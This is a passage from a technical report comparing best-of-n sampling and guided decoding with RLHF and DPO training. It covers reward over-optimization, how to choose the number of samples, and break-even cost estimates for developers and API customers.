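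Chittepu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the judges rate helpfulness and harmlessness. Across all methods and settings, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the 7B models. The researchers infer that GPT-4o-mini bases both ratings on one overall impression of the answer, so its ratings cannot show a trade-off between the two qualities. They recommend relying on the 7B models.

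That explanation is plausible, but the judges may also differ little from the selection models in how they score harm. PKU-Alignment, the group behind the Safe-RLHF code, released both of the 7B judges. If the judges and selection models do score harm similarly, the judges' scores would reflect differences that an outside reader would not notice. Human ratings of the same answers could show which explanation is right.

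Selection could also lower harm only so far, and training might have lowered it further. With λ = 0, the average harm score of best-of-20 on the Llama model was −3.50, where lower is safer. Meeting a limit of −4 required λ = 0.6, which brought the average to −4.13. Meeting a limit of −4.5 required λ = 17.4, which gives helpfulness almost no weight, and the average only fell to −4.52. No value of λ reached −5. With 20 samples, selection was already choosing nearly the safest answers the reference model produced.

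Best-of-20 did not clearly need less compute to set up than SafeDPO. It required training a reward model and a cost model, each on two A100 GPUs, and SafeDPO also trained on two. Compared with Safe-RLHF, which used four GPUs and also needs both scoring models, best-of-20 saves the reinforcement-learning stage. After launch, best-of-20 generates 20 answers and runs 40 scorings for each query.

### Guided decoding against PPO and DPO

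Guided decoding has no *n*, but the same question applies to it, because its supporters claim it can replace training. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, made one of the early claims of this kind. At each step, ARGS takes the *k* most likely next tokens and gives each one the score

model's score for the token + w · r(text so far, with the token added)

where *r* is the reward model's score and *w* sets its influence. The highest total wins.

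The comparison with training used the OPT-1.3b model and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. With *k* = 10 and *w* = 2, ARGS had an average reward of 5.98, compared with 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO. Khanov and colleagues call ARGS comparable to PPO, which is fair given the gap of 0.10. By the logistic formula, ARGS would win about 52 or 53 percent of contests against PPO and about 58 percent against DPO, where the gap is 0.33.

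The same reward model guided ARGS's decoding and produced these scores, so ARGS was optimizing the metric used to evaluate it. PPO had trained on that reward model too, but DPO had not. The DPO baseline also looks weak. It scored 0.096 for diversity, compared with 0.322 for ARGS. This measure is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are not repeats. If the three shares were equal, each would be about 46 percent for DPO, so more than half of the sequences in a typical DPO answer would be repeats.

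In a separate GPT-4 evaluation, ARGS won or tied against PPO 72.33 percent of the time. This is better evidence because the judge was independent, but counting ties as successes makes the method look stronger. In the main experiment, which used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 300 dialogue prompts, ARGS won or tied 54.33 percent of the time against random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens. It lost the other 45.67 percent, so if more than about 9 percent of the comparisons were ties, it lost more often than it won.

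The main reported gain over greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, was 19.56 percent in average reward. That percentage means little because reward scores have no natural zero. The difference was about 1.1 points, which the formula converts to a win rate of about 75 percent. When GPT-4 judged the responses, wins and ties together made up 64.33 percent.

Chittepu and colleagues got a much less favourable result when they ran ARGS on their 3B models. Their 7B judges rated every guided-decoding method the paper tested as less helpful than the untrained reference model, but also less harmful. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict on ARGS and its successor PARGS, which trains its reward model on unfinished text, but rated CD-Q, a form of Controlled Decoding, more favourably.

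They attribute the poor results to how each method scores unfinished text. ARGS uses a reward model trained on complete answers, so it has to score a kind of text it wasn't trained on. For example, a good answer can begin with "Have you tried", even though those words alone would be a poor answer. PARGS assumes that every fragment of a preferred answer deserves the same label as the whole, which may not be true. CD-Q trains a model to predict the reward the finished answer will receive.

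Tuning may account for some of the disagreement. Khanov and colleagues used a validation set to choose *w* = 1.5 for LLaMA and *w* = 2 for OPT, and found that reward rose with *w* up to a point and then fell. Chittepu and colleagues used *w* = 2 for all the guided methods. Because reward models differ in scale, a weight of 2 does not give the same amount of guidance in both studies, and it may have been too strong for the 3B models. The choice of judge probably accounts for more of the disagreement. ARGS did well on the score it was maximizing, while the 3B study used judges that played no part in decoding.

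### How the number varies with the data

Berdoz and colleagues found that the number of samples best-of-n needs to match another method can vary widely when only the dataset changes. They compared best-of-n with their own decoding method, which depends on a DPO model, so the experiment does not directly compare inference-time with training-time alignment. Four samples were enough on Skywork, a preference dataset, but 50 were not enough on Argilla or Nectar, even when the reward model that picked the answers was also the judge.

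Their results also show how much a second sample adds after training. The scores in the table are averages from the judging reward model and are comparable only within a row. "Best-of-2" means two answers drawn from the DPO model.

| Model and dataset | Reference model | DPO model | Best-of-2 on the DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3B, Argilla | 1.59 | 2.48 | 3.02 |
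| Llama 3B, OpenRLHF Mixture | 3.59 | 4.54 | 5.34 |
| Llama 3B, HH-RLHF | −1.89 | −1.83 | −1.65 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 7.93 | 8.45 | 9.04 |
| Llama 3B, Nectar | 0.72 | 1.45 | 2.15 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1.51 | 3.27 | 3.44 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 5.02 | 6.87 | 6.94 |

For the Llama rows, the team ran DPO on only a tenth of the available training pairs and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. There, the second sample often added about as much as training had, and on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Skywork it added more. The developers of the open OLMo-2 models had run DPO on a large mixture of preference data and updated all the weights. For the 7B version, training added 1.76 points and the second sample 0.17. Matching a weakly trained model will therefore tend to take fewer samples.

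People rated best-of-2 less highly than the reward models did. Berdoz and colleagues collected 502 judgments from 40 raters on answers from a 3B Llama model trained on Skywork, and used them to rank five systems. Best-of-2 on the DPO model came last, below the greedy answers of both the DPO model and the reference model. The exact order is unreliable. If the judgments were spread evenly over the ten possible pairings, each pairing had about 50, which leaves a margin of error of around 14 percentage points. Best-of-2 may have ranked low because a randomly sampled answer is often worse than the greedy one, and a reward model trained on little data may not make up the difference by choosing between two samples.

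### The sample counts in use

The same few values of *n* recur. The WebGPT team used 64 in 2021, Hosseini and colleagues used 64 and 128 in 2026, and Chittepu and colleagues used 20. All are far below the upper end of the counts obtained by converting a trained model's KL into samples. The researchers chose these values in advance, so a tie at *n* = 64 does not show whether 30 would have been enough. Raising *n* until selection catches up may not work either, because quality can decline at large *n* due to over-optimization.

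Most of this evidence comes from small models and older kinds of task. The recent comparisons of selection and training used reference models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and tested them on summaries and replies to single prompts. The ARGS dialogue experiment capped answers at 128 tokens. Only in WebGPT did the model work through several steps before answering, and selection did well there. The training was also modest, using published settings or a single pass over the data. Matching a model trained on a large preference dataset with a well-tuned recipe should take more samples than these experiments suggest.

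The table sets out the direct contests. "Guided" marks the methods that steer each token instead of drawing *n* answers.

| Study | Reference model | Task | *n* | Trained rival | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | GPT-3 with web browsing | answering questions | 64 | reinforcement learning, same reward model | people | best-of-64 won 68% against the starting model, the trained rival 58% |
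| Hosseini and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | summarization | 64, Best-of-Nash | DPO | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | win rate up from 62.9% to 73.5%, close to DPO |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B | general helpfulness | 64, Best-of-Nash | Nash-MD | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.5% against 41.5% |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3B | helpful and harmless answers | 20 | SafeDPO | 7B reward and cost models | best-of-20 more helpful, about as harmless |
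| Chittepu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3B | helpful and harmless answers | 20 | SafeDPO | GPT-4o-mini | comparable |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3B | helpful and harmless answers | 20 | Safe-RLHF | both judges | Safe-RLHF had the better trade-off |
| Khanov and colleagues | OPT, 1.3B | Stanford Human Preferences | guided, *k* = 10 | PPO and DPO | the guiding reward model | ARGS 5.98, PPO 5.88, DPO 5.65 |
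| Chittepu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3B | helpful and harmless answers | guided (ARGS), *k* = 50 | Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO | both judges | ARGS poor on helpfulness, below the reference model according to the 7B judges |

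## Choosing the number of samples

Drawing more answers raises the selected answer's average reward-model score, but the gain in win rate levels off, and past some point the selected answers can get worse. A reward model is trained on typical answers and occasionally gives a bad one a very high score. If one answer in a thousand is a bad one that outscores every good one, best-of-16 returns a bad answer about 1.6 percent of the time, best-of-64 about 6 percent, and best-of-1,000 about 63 percent.

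Quality declines this way only if the scoring errors get worse on unusual answers. Gao and colleagues work through the case of ordinary noise, where a score equals true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise vary equally, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality, so more samples still help, though less than the scores suggest. They use length as an example of an error that gets worse. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful.

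### The rise and fall of quality

In their experiments with proxy and gold reward models, Gao and colleagues write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, whose own gold score they set to zero. Two formulas fit the gold scores:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Here *a* sets how fast quality first improves, and *b* sets how much over-optimization then lowers it. The team chose the first formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000. In both methods, *b* decreased smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. More preference data also raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimization. A reference model five times larger gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL.

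The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at d = a/(2b). Near the peak, the gain changes slowly with *n* because KL grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Suppose the peak lies at 4 nats, or about 148 samples. By the formula, 15 samples give 89 percent of the maximum gain with about a tenth of the compute, while 1,480 samples give about 93 percent with ten times the compute. The peak's location depends on the reward model, so these numbers do not carry over to other systems.

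### Over-optimization during training

Training has the same weakness. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score peaked higher. With the same reward model, a trained model may therefore reach a higher quality than best-of-n reaches at any *n*. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL and worked much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their settings.

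DPO-style methods over-optimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fit them well. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not eliminate over-optimization.

One remedy for over-optimization is to use several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each response by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. Either rule prevented over-optimization in best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, the most they tested, even when they mislabeled a quarter of the preference pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators.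 With the mislabeled pairs, a plain average did not prevent it, since one model that scores a response far too high can still pull the average up. In reinforcement learning, both rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimization.

The ensemble of five reward models costs more under best-of-n than in training, because the developer pays for five times as many scorings on every query instead of paying for the extra scoring only before launch.

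### Coverage and the case against best-of-n

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how well any selection method can perform when the reward model is imperfect. The limit depends on coverage, which is how readily the reference model produces the answers that a better target model would give. For each answer from the target, divide its probability under the target by its probability under the reference model. The coverage coefficient *C* is the average of this ratio over the target's answers, so a low *C* means good coverage. If the reference model answers a question correctly one time in 20, and the target gives only those correct answers in the same relative proportions, *C* is 20.

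Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case every method falls short of the target's average quality by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

With *C* = 20 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many samples the developer draws.

Best-of-n does worse than this limit. For quality scored from 0 to 1 and leaving out constant factors, its shortfall is at most

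C · log(1/ε) / n + √(n · ε²)

The first term falls as *n* grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because best-of-n can make any answer up to *n* times as likely as under the reference model. An error on a rare answer barely affects the reward model's average error, but selection can multiply its effect by up to *n*. The best *n* balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall that scales with ε^(2/3) instead of ε. At ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large as ε. The developer has only one setting, *n*, to control both how widely to search and how far to trust the scores.

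Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two decisions:

1. Draw *N* answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff at which the average of max(0, score − cutoff) / β over all the answers equals 1. The developer sets β, and a larger β lowers the cutoff.
3. Go through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its excess over the cutoff, and return the first one accepted.

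With four answers scoring 0, 1, 2 and 3 and β = 1, the cutoff is ⅔, and the rule aims to return the top answer 58 percent of the time, the next 33 percent and the third 8 percent. At β = 0.25 it returns only the top answer, as best-of-4 would. The method uses rarity as a stand-in for uncertainty instead of estimating uncertainty for each answer, and β caps how much more likely any rare, high-scoring answer can become. That cap does not change as *N* grows, so the guarantee does not change either.

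The tests in the experiments included GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the reference model with a budget of 8,192 samples. OASST was the smallest of the four reward models and ARMO the largest.

| Reference model | Best-of-n, OASST | Pessimism, OASST | Best-of-n, ARMO | Pessimism, ARMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
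| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-n was less accurate than a single draw for every reference model, and InferenceTimePessimism avoided this loss. With the strong one, best-of-n was slightly to clearly better. The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism, because the team picked the best β for each case but left *n* at 8,192. They found that the two methods performed about equally when *n* was well chosen. Changing the reward model mattered far more than changing the selection rule. For Mistral-7B, it moved best-of-n by 76 points, while changing the rule moved the result by at most 16. A developer would therefore do better to spend first on the reward model, which is a one-off cost.

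### A kinder verdict by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the case against best-of-n, although Block co-wrote the earlier paper. They object to the measure it uses. Outside tasks with right and wrong answers, nobody observes a true numerical reward. Developers see which of two answers a judge prefers, and they train reward models on such comparisons. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the answer best-of-n picks.

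They therefore measure results by win rate, and reward-model error by how often the reward model and the true preference disagree about two answers drawn from the reference model. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse than a simpler rule. The conclusions differ from those based on average reward because missing a rare, outstanding answer can lower average reward a great deal, but counts as only one loss in the win rate, however good the answer was.

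The same property is a risk for alignment, because if one answer in a hundred is disastrous, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point. Average reward can reflect the full damage if the reward scale gives harm enough weight, so the earlier paper's measure suits rare harms better.

Over-optimization remains a problem under the new measure. The bound on best-of-n's shortfall includes a term that grows in proportion to *n* times the rate at which the reward model disagrees with the judge. The bound also offers little practical guidance for the reward models developers have. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement among human annotators at 60 to 75 percent. If a reward model disagreed with the judge on a quarter of pairs, the term would exceed 1, the largest possible shortfall, at about three samples, ignoring constant factors.

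Sriraman and Block propose a safeguard in which the developer fixes a number *M*, draws *N* answers and picks at random from the top *N*/*M*. With *M* = 16 and *N* = 160, the developer picks from the ten highest-scoring answers. Extra samples then do no systematic harm but help little, since the guarantee improves only by a term of 1/*N*. The developer still has to choose *M*, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual method.

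### Finding the peak with real outcomes

The reward model's scores cannot locate the peak, because they keep rising after quality has begun to fall. The developer needs true outcomes, such as human ratings or verified answers, on prompts that were not used to train the reward model. The developer can draw a large pool of answers to each prompt, score them all with the reward model, and find the true outcome for each. The same pool can then be used to estimate quality at every smaller *n*. A pool of four, for example, contains six possible pairs. The highest-scoring answer is selected in three of them, the second in two and the third in one, so weighting their true outcomes by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 gives the expected result of best-of-2. Repeating the calculation for each *n* shows where quality peaks, and the developer can choose that *n*, or a smaller one if the last gains in quality aren't worth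 the compute.

Rating every answer is expensive. With 1,000 prompts and 512 answers each, people would have to rate 512,000 answers. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one true outcome per prompt, which a company may already have in its logs. It also works for a customer who can sample from a model through an API but cannot see the probabilities the model assigns to answers.

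Their method weights each logged outcome by n · uⁿ⁻¹, the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of an answer of rank *u*. At *n* = 8, an answer at rank 0.9 gets a weight of 3.8, and one at rank 0.5 gets 0.06. The method estimates the rank by drawing extra answers to the same prompt and finding the fraction that score lower. To reduce noise, it predicts outcomes with a second model and uses the weighted logs to correct that model's errors. In a synthetic test at *n* = 256, the average error was 0.369 for the predictions alone and 0.003 for the corrected estimate.

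They also ran best-of-n on 1,319 GSM8K problems with three small reference models, storing 512 answers to each problem. As *n* increased, the average score of the selected answer kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell.

Picking the *n* with the highest estimated value is risky because the highest of several noisy estimates is often high by chance. Under a more cautious rule from Schweisthal and colleagues, the developer computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement for each candidate *n*, widened to account for the search over candidates, and picks the *n* with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, the developer keeps a single sample. In a test with a capable reference model and a weak reward model, where always using 256 samples often did harm, this rule chose a harmful *n* less often than picking the highest estimate did.

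The estimates lose precision as *n* grows. Of 1,319 logged answers, only about five would rank in the top 1/256, and these receive much of the weight at *n* = 256. The no-harm guarantee holds only approximately in small datasets. A new reference model, a retrained reward model or a shift in users' questions can also move the peak, so the developer should repeat the measurement after any of these changes.

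### Answers the reference model almost never gives

Even a perfect reward model cannot select an answer that was never sampled. If the reference model gives an acceptable answer once in 10,000 tries, 64 samples contain one about 0.6 percent of the time, and a 50 percent chance of getting one takes about 6,900 samples. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 6,900 samples would take about 23 minutes of GPU time per question. Sriraman and Block prove that no selection rule removes the need for many samples in general. When a target model makes some answers *M* times as likely as the reference model does, matching it can take roughly *M* samples even if every score is correct. This limit probably explains why Chittepu and colleagues found no setting of their harm penalty that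 made best-of-20 as safe as they required.

Training can go further because it can make initially rare answers common. A good answer found once during training can also improve replies to many later prompts, whereas best-of-n has to search again for every query. Reinforcement learning still trains only on the model's own answers, so it may find nothing to reward if none of them are good. Instruction fine-tuning is the more direct remedy when the reference model lacks a behavior altogether, because human demonstrations can supply the missing answers.

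## Working out the break-even number of queries

Once a developer has a value of *n* that matches the trained model, or a fair guess at one, comparing costs takes a few lines of arithmetic. Each route costs *F* + *c* · *q* after *q* queries, and the two totals are equal at the break-even volume

q* = (F_train − F_run) / (c_run − c_train)

Below q* the run-time route is cheaper, and above it training is.

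### The costs that cancel

With the same reward model, RLHF and best-of-n share every cost before launch, from the demonstrations to the reward model, except the reinforcement-learning stage, whose cost we can call *R*. After launch, both read the user's prompt and write one answer, so best-of-n adds *n* − 1 extra answers and *n* scorings to each query. If writing an answer costs *G* and scoring one costs *S*, then

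q* = R / ((n − 1) · G + n · S)

Türkoğlu notes that published figures for training compute leave out the cost of collecting human labels. This doesn't affect the break-even number of queries, because that cost also cancels.

For DPO, the numerator is the cost of the DPO run minus the cost of training the reward model. If the reward model is as large as the model being aligned, the difference is close to zero, and DPO is cheaper almost from the first query. If the developer downloads a ready-made reward model instead, the numerator also includes the cost of DPO's labels.

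### InstructGPT

OpenAI published enough about InstructGPT to fill in the formula. Ouyang and colleagues report that training the 175-billion-parameter model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 4.9 for its instruction fine-tuning and 3,640 for training GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, so RLHF took about 5.2 × 10²¹ operations.

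A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. At 175 billion parameters, a 300-token answer takes about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ operations. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, so scoring the answer takes about 3.6 × 10¹², or 3 percent as much. With 16 samples the extra cost per query is

15 × 1.05 × 10¹⁴ + 16 × 3.6 × 10¹² ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations

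and dividing the training cost by this gives a break-even volume of about 3.2 million queries. A service with a billion weekly users who each ask one question a week would pass that in 32 minutes.

The cancelled terms are small. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that training the reward model took 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a thousandth of the RLHF figure. The estimate counts one answer per prompt, although labelers ranked between four and nine, but even nine times the estimate is below 1 percent of the RLHF figure. The same paper puts the reinforcement-learning stage at 256,000 episodes, each of which involves generating one answer, scoring it and training on it. Each episode therefore took about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly as many as best-of-16 adds over 12 live queries.

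The 3.2 million is an order-of-magnitude figure for a model from 2022, and several of the inputs could move it:

- The 60 petaflop/s-days include the ordinary text prediction that OpenAI mixed in to protect the model's other skills. Plain RLHF would have cost less and broken even sooner.
- The figure covers one training run. Ouyang and colleagues put data collection and all training compute, experiments included, at "a fraction" of what GPT-3 cost. If they had spent the full 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the break-even volume would be about 190 million queries, or 32 hours of traffic for the same service.
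- An answer of 300 tokens is long for that period. The labelers' demonstrations averaged 38 tokens on prompts they wrote themselves and 88 on customers' prompts. At 88 tokens the break-even volume is about 11 million.
- Counting operations treats all of them as equally expensive, but generating text one token at a time leaves a GPU waiting on its memory for much of the time. The run-time route is nearly all generation, so a count of operations probably flatters it.

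Nobody tested whether best-of-16 would have matched InstructGPT, so the choice of 16 is only an illustration.

DPO, published a year later, would have cut the break-even volume much further. Suppose OpenAI had trained the 175B model on one pair of answers for each of the 33,000 ranked prompts, with each prompt and answer together filling 2,048 tokens. At six operations per parameter per token for training, plus two for running the reference model, the run would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Best-of-16 would use that much extra compute in about 120,000 queries.

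### A small firm with an open 8B model

A firm that downloads an open model of about 8 billion parameters can estimate its training cost from GPU time. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, timed their open-source RLHF software on Llama 2. Training the 7-billion-parameter model, which is close enough in size to stand in for an 8B one, took 471 seconds for 1,024 prompts on 16 A800 GPUs, or 7.4 GPU-seconds per prompt. At that rate, their test run of 80,000 prompts takes about 164 GPU-hours. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, uses a cloud price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for an H100, a newer GPU, with $2 as typical. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $330.

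The same timings give the cost of best-of-n. Four of the 16 GPUs wrote the 1,024 answers in 263 seconds, which is about one GPU-second per answer, and scoring took at most 0.06. Best-of-16 then adds about 16.4 GPU-seconds to each query, a little under a cent, and

80,000 × 7.4 / 16.4 ≈ 36,000 queries

A firm that handles 1,000 queries a day breaks even in five weeks. With *n* = 4, it breaks even after about 176,000 queries, or nearly six months.

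Model size hardly changes the break-even volume, because a larger model needs more GPU time in both training and service. The 70-billion-parameter model works out at 140 GPU-seconds per training prompt and about 35 per answer, and its break-even volume for best-of-16 is about 20,000 queries. The generation speeds are from 2024, and today's serving software may be much faster. If answers took a tenth of the GPU time in both training and service, the 7B model's break-even volume would rise to about 114,000.

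Compute is probably not the main cost for such a firm. Suppose an engineer needs one more week to get a trained model ready than to set up best-of-n, and that week costs $3,000. The break-even volume is then about 365,000 queries, or a year's traffic at 1,000 a day.

The extra cost per query may also be zero, because firms usually rent a GPU by the hour, whether or not it is busy. At 17.5 GPU-seconds per query, one GPU can run best-of-16 about 4,900 times a day. A firm with 1,000 queries a day needs that GPU anyway, so the 15 extra answers use time it has already paid for, and it never recovers the compute cost of training. This changes if queries cluster at busy hours and the firm has to rent a second GPU.

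The firm would probably try DPO before RLHF. In the OpenRLHF test, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model to its starting model in 63.5 percent of comparisons and the DPO model in 60.1 percent. The standard error was 3.8 points on each, so the test, which used 160 prompts, did not show a clear difference between them. Hu and colleagues trained the DPO model on the same preference samples as the reward model, about 200,000 of them, so for a firm that has to train its own reward model, the break-even number of queries, measured in compute, is again close to zero.

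### A firm that can only use an API

Many firms use a vendor's model through an API and pay per token, so they can change its weights only if the vendor sells fine-tuning.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never run fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2, OpenAI cut off those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. Tessl (2026), a software company, notes that businesses can still buy managed fine-tuning for Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and for Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

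The life of the base model limits how many queries can share the cost of fine-tuning. OpenAI runs a tuned model only until it retires the base model. It released GPT-4.1 nano on April 14, 2025, and set the shutdown date for tuned versions 18 months later, on October 23, 2026. A firm that tuned the model a year after its release would have six months to recover the cost.

The run-time route stays open to any API customer, who can request several answers and score them with a reward model of its own. OpenAI lists these prices per million tokens for the GPT-6 family:

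| Model | Input | Output | One answer (200 tokens in, 300 out) | 15 extra answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.017 | $0.26 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.0034 | $0.051 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.00017 | $0.0026 |

On GPT-6 Sol, best-of-16 adds $51 a day at 1,000 queries a day, or about $9,300 over six months, excluding the cost of scoring. If a comparable model could be tuned and would last six months, tuning it would have to cost less than that, including staff time, to save money. The limit is lower if the vendor charges more per token for a tuned model.

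Instead of tuning a model or selecting among its answers, the firm could buy one answer from the next model up. At list prices, sixteen answers from Luna cost less than one from Sol, and five from Sol cost the same as one from Astra. The firm should check whether that single answer is better than what sampling or training would produce before paying for either.

With long prompts, the cost depends on how the vendor charges for rereading the same text. Reading a 10,000-token prompt with Astra costs $0.10, so 15 repeat readings would cost $1.50 at full price. OpenAI charges a tenth of that price for input it has recently stored, which cuts the repeats to $0.15 if the later requests arrive after the first has stored the prompt. OpenAI also offers half-price processing in its Batch and Flex tiers, according to its page for *GPT-6 Astra*, which suits work where nobody is waiting for the answer.

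Vendors also sell ready-made extra inference compute. The *GPT-6 Astra Pro* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many models, describes the Pro tier as the same underlying model at the same token prices. Pro mode uses far more reasoning tokens, so a typical request costs "several times more" and takes much longer. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the mode draws several answers in parallel or writes one longer chain of reasoning. OpenRouter recommends Pro for hard, high-stakes problems and the standard model for everyday chat.

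### What moves the answer

The InstructGPT case is a convenient base for seeing which inputs matter. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Break-even volume |
|---|---|
| None (300-token answers, *n* = 16, 6B reward model, one run) | 3.2 million |
| *n* = 4 | 16 million |
| *n* = 64 | 760,000 |
| A 175B reward model instead of a 6B one | 1.6 million |
| 8,793 reasoning tokens before each answer, DeepSeek-R1's average in mathematics | 105,000 |
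| Development costing 12 times the final run | 38 million |
| 100 customized models, each with its own RLHF run | 320 million in total |

The number of samples, *n*, matters most when it is small. Halving *n* from 64 to 32 doubles the break-even volume, and halving it from 4 to 2 triples it. A developer who needs only two samples to match the trained model may have little reason to train. The trained model's longer answers also matter more when *n* is small. If RLHF makes answers 50 percent longer, the trained model generates the equivalent of an extra half-answer per query. That is trivial next to the 15 extra answers sampled when *n* is 16, but it is about half the cost of the one extra answer sampled when *n* is 2.

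The reasoning row exaggerates the effect of answer length on the break-even volume because it holds the training bill fixed. A reasoning model also writes its reasoning during training, so its rollouts get longer and *R* rises too. If rollouts are as long as live answers, length multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by about the same factor and nearly cancels. Length changes the break-even volume when live answers are much longer or shorter than the training ones, or when the developer has already paid for training. Longer answers still make any mistake in choosing *n* more expensive. OpenAI notes that higher reasoning effort doesn't change a model's price per token but can change the total cost by changing the number of tokens.

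The factor of 12 for failed and exploratory runs is the Olmo 3 project's ratio of development cost to final-run cost for reinforcement learning. At $2 an hour, the final runs cost about $230,000 and development cost $2.8 million. For DPO, the project's figures are about $4,000 and $135,000. Failed attempts at a reward model for best-of-n usually cost less.

Each retrained version has to handle enough queries to recover its own training cost. If the developer in the InstructGPT case retrained every month, each version would need 3.2 million queries within the month to break even, or about 105,000 a day. Selection avoids only part of this cost, because a shift in users' questions can also make the reward model out of date, and updating it then adds to the cost of both methods.

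A firm that customizes a model for many clients with different rules needs to calculate the break-even volume separately for each client. With two hundred clients on the small firm's 8B model, each client would need 36,000 queries to break even. Run-time methods suit this case when the clients differ only in settings that take little compute to adjust. In the harm-penalty experiments described earlier, finding a new value of λ took about two minutes of compute. If every client needs its own reward model, the firm bears that cost once per client with either run-time methods or RLHF.

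### What selection would cost a large developer

Company-wide spending shows the scale at which this matters. Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic, which develops Claude, and of MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts for their stock-market listings in January 2026. The last column is the inference bill multiplied by 15, a rough ceiling on what best-of-16 would add if the company applied it to every query. The ceiling is rough because it leaves out the cost of scoring the responses but includes reading the prompt 16 times, which a company running its own model can avoid.

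| Company and period | Compute for research and development | Compute for inference | Best-of-16 on everything, extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $40 billion |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $570 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $135 million |

Best-of-2 on all traffic would have cost Anthropic up to $2.7 billion in 2025, more than half its revenue of $4.5 billion. Its entire research compute, of which alignment training is only a part, cost $4.1 billion. At that volume of traffic, no plausible post-training run costs enough to make best-of-16 on all traffic the cheaper choice. Z.ai's inference bill, by contrast, was so small that generating sixteen answers to every question would still have cost less than its research compute. A more useful comparison would be with alignment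 training alone, but the accounts do not list that cost separately.

Large developers can still use selection for some queries. If one in a thousand is sensitive enough to justify 16 samples, the inference bill rises by about 1.5 percent.

### Falling inference prices

The formula so far uses a fixed price per query. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that paying for inference on every use is a persistent burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that per-use costs can be high at first but disputes that they stay high. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year as smaller models match older large ones, reasoning gets shorter, serving software improves and hardware gets cheaper.

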